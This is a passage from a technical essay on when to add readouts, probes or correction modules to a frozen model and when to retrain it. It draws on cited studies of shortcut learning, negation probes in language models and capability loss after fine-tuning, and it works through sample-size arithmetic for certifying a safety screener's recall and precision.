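The customer in the earlier example wants the screener to reach a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60. Suppose the operator labels a random sample of 800 requests and gets the same counts as in the original table. Flagging bins A, B and C gives a precision of 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.025. The customer's target of 0.60 is six standard errors higher, so an unlucky sample can't explain the shortfall. If the customer had asked for 0.47, the operator would need more labels before attributing the shortfall to the model.

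A small sample can also make a feasible constraint look infeasible. Certifying a recall of 0.90 with 95% confidence requires an observed recall of 0.94 with 200 harmful examples, but only 0.91 with 2,000. If a rule's true recall is 0.92, the operator therefore needs to label more examples rather than retrain the model.

With two classes and a threshold chosen on labeled data, recalibration can't help unless it changes the ranking of the scores. It matters more when there are many classes, or when groups need different corrections. Suppose again that half of bin C is in English, with a 0.1 probability of harm, and the other half is in other languages, with a probability of 0.3. At a recall of 0.85, scores that take the language into account raise the best achievable precision from 0.49 to 0.57. At a recall of 0.90 they make no difference, because the screener has to flag all of bin C. The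 operator now knows that the score is not enough, even with the language added, but doesn't know whether the missing information is present inside the model.

### Reading the representation again

Much of the evidence on new readouts comes from image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied bird pictures in which 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network trained on these pictures classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly. On pictures with a plain grey background, the same network reached 93.7%, while a network trained on plain-background pictures reached 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight.

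The remedy is last-layer retraining, which keeps the rest of the network and fits a new final layer on a small dataset in which the background doesn't predict the label. The new layer can sit outside the frozen model, so this is a form of post-hoc correction. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, and accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%. In some of Kirichenko and colleagues' other tests, a new final layer recovered the relevant feature from networks whose original worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the layer worked much less well when the shortcut predicted the label in every training example and the relevant feature was also far harder to learn.

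In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from last-layer retraining came mainly from better-balanced data. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that it helps even if the new data contain the same shortcut as the old. Hill and colleagues tested this on four datasets while controlling the share of examples that contradict the shortcut. When that share was the same in initial training and retraining, retraining the last layer did not improve on ordinary training. An operator who fits a readout therefore needs labeled cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

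Language models can also fail to use information they represent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, using 748 pairs of one true and one false statement. Laubrock also trained linear probes, which are simple readouts, on the models' internal states. The table gives results for two models, converted to AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

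| Statements and model | Probe on the base model | Base model's answers | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, OLMo 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Negated, Apertus | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Other facts, OLMo 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Other facts, Apertus | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The base version of Apertus usually ranked the false statement above the true one, although a probe could separate them perfectly. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers. It made little difference on the other facts, where the main limit was the models' knowledge. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, got every negated statement right without fine-tuning.

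An operator who only needed these true-or-false judgments could have used the probe and left the weights unchanged. But a probe returns only one number, so if the model also has to handle negation correctly in the text it writes, fine-tuning may be the more practical fix.

Fine-tuning changed the model's representation of the statement as well as the readout. Laubrock copied only the internal states for the statement from a fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model at layer 12 of 32. This transferred 82% of the improvement.

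### When a readout misleads

A readout may fail because it is attached in the wrong place. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used images that combine a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit, which is only a shortcut. They replaced each part in turn and measured what share of the resulting change in the prediction came from the photograph. Retraining the last layer raised this share from 69.9% to 81.6%. Just before that layer, the network averages over all positions in the image, which mixes information from the two parts. A new readout attached before the averaging reached 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the shortcut.

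A readout can also seem to succeed when it has learned very little. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained probes to predict which of five common ingredients a model would leave out of a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. But a rule that used only how often the model left out each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. The best probe read layer 24 of 32. A linear probe on the final layer scored only 68.4%, so an operator who tried only that layer would have missed the signal.

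The natural baseline for retraining a screener is the old score at its best threshold, not at the threshold in use. Le and colleagues retrained the last layer of a skin-cancer classifier that had learned a shortcut from its training data, where many benign images but no malignant ones showed a colored patch on the skin. Among images without a patch, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant cases but fell from 94.3% to 77.7% on benign ones. The average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so a lower threshold on the old score might have had much the same effect. Among images with a patch, the average rose from 82.5% to 97.2%, which is a real improvement.

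A method that works on one kind of input may not work on another. Laubrock trained probes on ordinary statements and applied them to negated ones. The probes ranked most true-false pairs the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.18 for the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 for Apertus. They apparently tracked whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". An operator who had labeled only ordinary statements might have concluded that the models did not represent negation.

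Before deciding that information is missing, the operator can try several layers and a more flexible readout, and compare results using half the labels with results using all of them. If accuracy is still rising with the number of labels, the readout may just need more labels.

### Can anyone do the task from these inputs?

In some tasks, the inputs clearly contain enough information to determine the answer, because a program can compute it from them. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, arithmetic rules to apply to records of three numbers. On rules that were not in the training questions, the model chose the right option 38.1% of the time. A readout on the frozen model raised this to 42.5%. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of adjustments to the weights, raised it to 57.1%. In another test, a simpler readout added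 0.4 percentage points, while fine-tuning added about 19.

This pattern suggests changing the weights, because a small readout can't easily supply a calculation that the frozen model never carried out. However, Lai and colleagues did not ensure that the two methods had learned the training rules equally well, so a better readout might have closed some of the gap.

A robotics example uses a stronger readout, a trained transformer. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a controller in which the transformer turns the output of a pretrained image encoder into movements. The robot completed 97.0% of simulated tasks when they fine-tuned the encoder along with the rest of the controller, but 77.2% when they kept the encoder frozen. The camera images were the same in both cases.

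Fine-tuning does not always change the representation enough. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a theoretical analysis of linear readouts, calls task-relevant directions outside the inherited representation "missing signal". Full fine-tuning may add some of these directions, but if it starts with a small new output layer, the encoder may barely change, and the result then resembles a readout. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses a linear probe on the frozen model to measure the representation that, according to the paper's title, determines how well fine-tuning generalizes. A failed probe may therefore also be a warning about light fine-tuning.

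Even if the stronger model or the expert also fails, the inputs may still contain the answer. As Laubrock notes, people do little better than chance at telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, but classifiers that use word frequencies separate them well. Most of the language models in the study were poor at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The operator should also train a classifier directly on the inputs before giving up on them. An expert's success can also mislead if the expert knows something about the case that the input leaves out.

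For the screener, a readout reaches a precision of exactly 0.60 at the required recall, which leaves no room for sampling error. The operator could retrain the screener, but a second model for bin C might be cheaper.

### What retraining costs

A model can lose abilities as it learns new ones. In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, Kishore (2026) compared low-rank fine-tuning of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, with a correction module on the frozen model. The module reads the model's last internal state and adjusts the score of every possible next token. The table shows the number of correct answers.

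| Test | Questions | Frozen model | With module | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 60 | 7 | 32 | 50 |
| Reworded exam | 120 | not measured | 52 | 93 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 200 | 125 | 125 | 64 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 200 | 144 | 144 | 110 |
| Car-wash questions | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The frozen model answered 53.3% of the exam questions correctly with the module and 83.3% after fine-tuning, but Kishore mistakenly reports these figures as the shares of the frozen model's errors that each method corrected. On its own, the frozen model got 53 of the 60 questions wrong. If neither method spoiled any of its seven correct answers, the module fixed 25 errors, or 47%, and fine-tuning fixed 43, or 81%. All 60 questions also appear word for word in the training data, and the reworded exam mostly adds phrases such as "Can you answer", so the results are weak evidence about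 errors on new questions.

Fine-tuning lowered the other scores by 17 to 75 percentage points. The 30.5-point loss on MMLU and the 17-point loss on BoolQ are too large to be sampling noise. The 75-point loss was measured on eight questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 30% would get all eight wrong about 6% of the time.

The experiment does not show that changing weights always reduces a model's abilities this much. The module's training penalized departures from the original model's predictions, but Kishore mentions no such penalty for the fine-tuned model. Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities either. In an exploratory run, a module that altered the internal state at layer 7 reduced MMLU accuracy to 13% on a small sample. The operator can always switch off a module, and can switch off low-rank adjustments too if they are stored separately.

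Fine-tuning can damage abilities closely related to the behavior it targets. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The share of dishes without any of them rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked what a professional chef would use, the original model named at least one of the ingredients for 93% of dishes, while the fine-tuned versions did so for only 36% or 14%, depending on the training method. Training had taught the model to avoid the words in general. Agarwal also tried a reward meant to teach the model the difference between its own recipes and a chef's, but compliance stayed at about 3%.

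A model that stops showing an ability after fine-tuning may still retain the underlying information. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behavior from slower drift in the representation, so a readout might still recover the ability after a short round of fine-tuning.

Retraining can also require data that the operator doesn't have. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer et al., 2024) points out that cleaning the training data takes a lot of manual work, and that even partial retraining can strengthen unlabeled shortcuts.

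A retrained model needs validation, perhaps a new regulatory filing, and a new calibration set, because the old thresholds no longer apply. Readouts built for the old model may also stop working. Laubrock moved probes between base models and their post-trained versions. The probes transferred with little loss when they read the model's internal states on the text itself, but often did much worse at the position where the model forms its answer.

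### Does a patch hide the fault?

A corrected model can pass its tests while the original fault remains inside it. In the skin-cancer classifier, for example, Le and colleagues found that some of the internal units used by the new layer responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. In some images, the corrected model still responded to the patch. If a clinic started using patches of another color, or put them on other patients, the old error could return.

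Patches that act inside a model can also cause new errors. Bareeva and colleagues describe a horse detector that uses the hurdles in many photographs of horses as a shortcut. Suppressing the model's internal signal for hurdles can weaken its signal for stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses. Their method therefore applies the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the model detects a hurdle or predicts a class that the shortcut affects.

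These are good reasons to test a patch on cases where the shortcut is absent or reversed, and to retest it when the inputs change. They are weaker reasons to prefer retraining, because a retrained model can keep the same shortcut if the shortcut still works on its training data. A patch at least leaves the original output available, so the operator can log every case where the patch changes the decision and see where the fault matters. If the patch overrides the model in a large share of cases, or needs a new exception every few weeks, replacing the model becomes more attractive.

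### The retrained model needs a check too

Retraining may make a constraint achievable, but it doesn't prove that the new model meets it. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on general conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled examples of news written by people and by AI. Adding the examples raised the AUROC from about 0.48 to 0.94 on articles from another newspaper and from 0.47 to 0.84 on textbook summaries. On chat messages, it fell from 0.51 to 0.34, which is worse than guessing, and a test on news alone would not have shown this. Features that indicate AI writing in news tend to indicate human writing in chats.

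The arithmetic experiment had a similar weakness. Lai and colleagues looked at small sets of questions whose right answers all differed from those given by the most similar training rule. Depending on which rules were in the training data, fine-tuning either raised accuracy on these questions from 22.4% to 31.3% or lowered it from 20.5% to 14.4%.

An exact check, where one exists, can catch violations that remain after training. The fine-tuned recipe models still used a forbidden ingredient in about one dish in ten, although a simple text search can find these ingredients in any recipe that contains them. Agarwal tested 100 dishes, and even if none had failed, the test would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3%.

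A retrained model is frozen again once it is deployed, so its operator still has to choose and certify a threshold, using labels that were not used for training. Suppose the screener's operator has 800 labeled requests, 200 of them harmful, and uses half of each group for fine-tuning. That leaves 100 harmful examples to certify a recall of 0.90. The operator can allow at most 4 misses among them, so the new model needs an observed recall of at least 0.96, compared with 0.94 if all 200 had been available.
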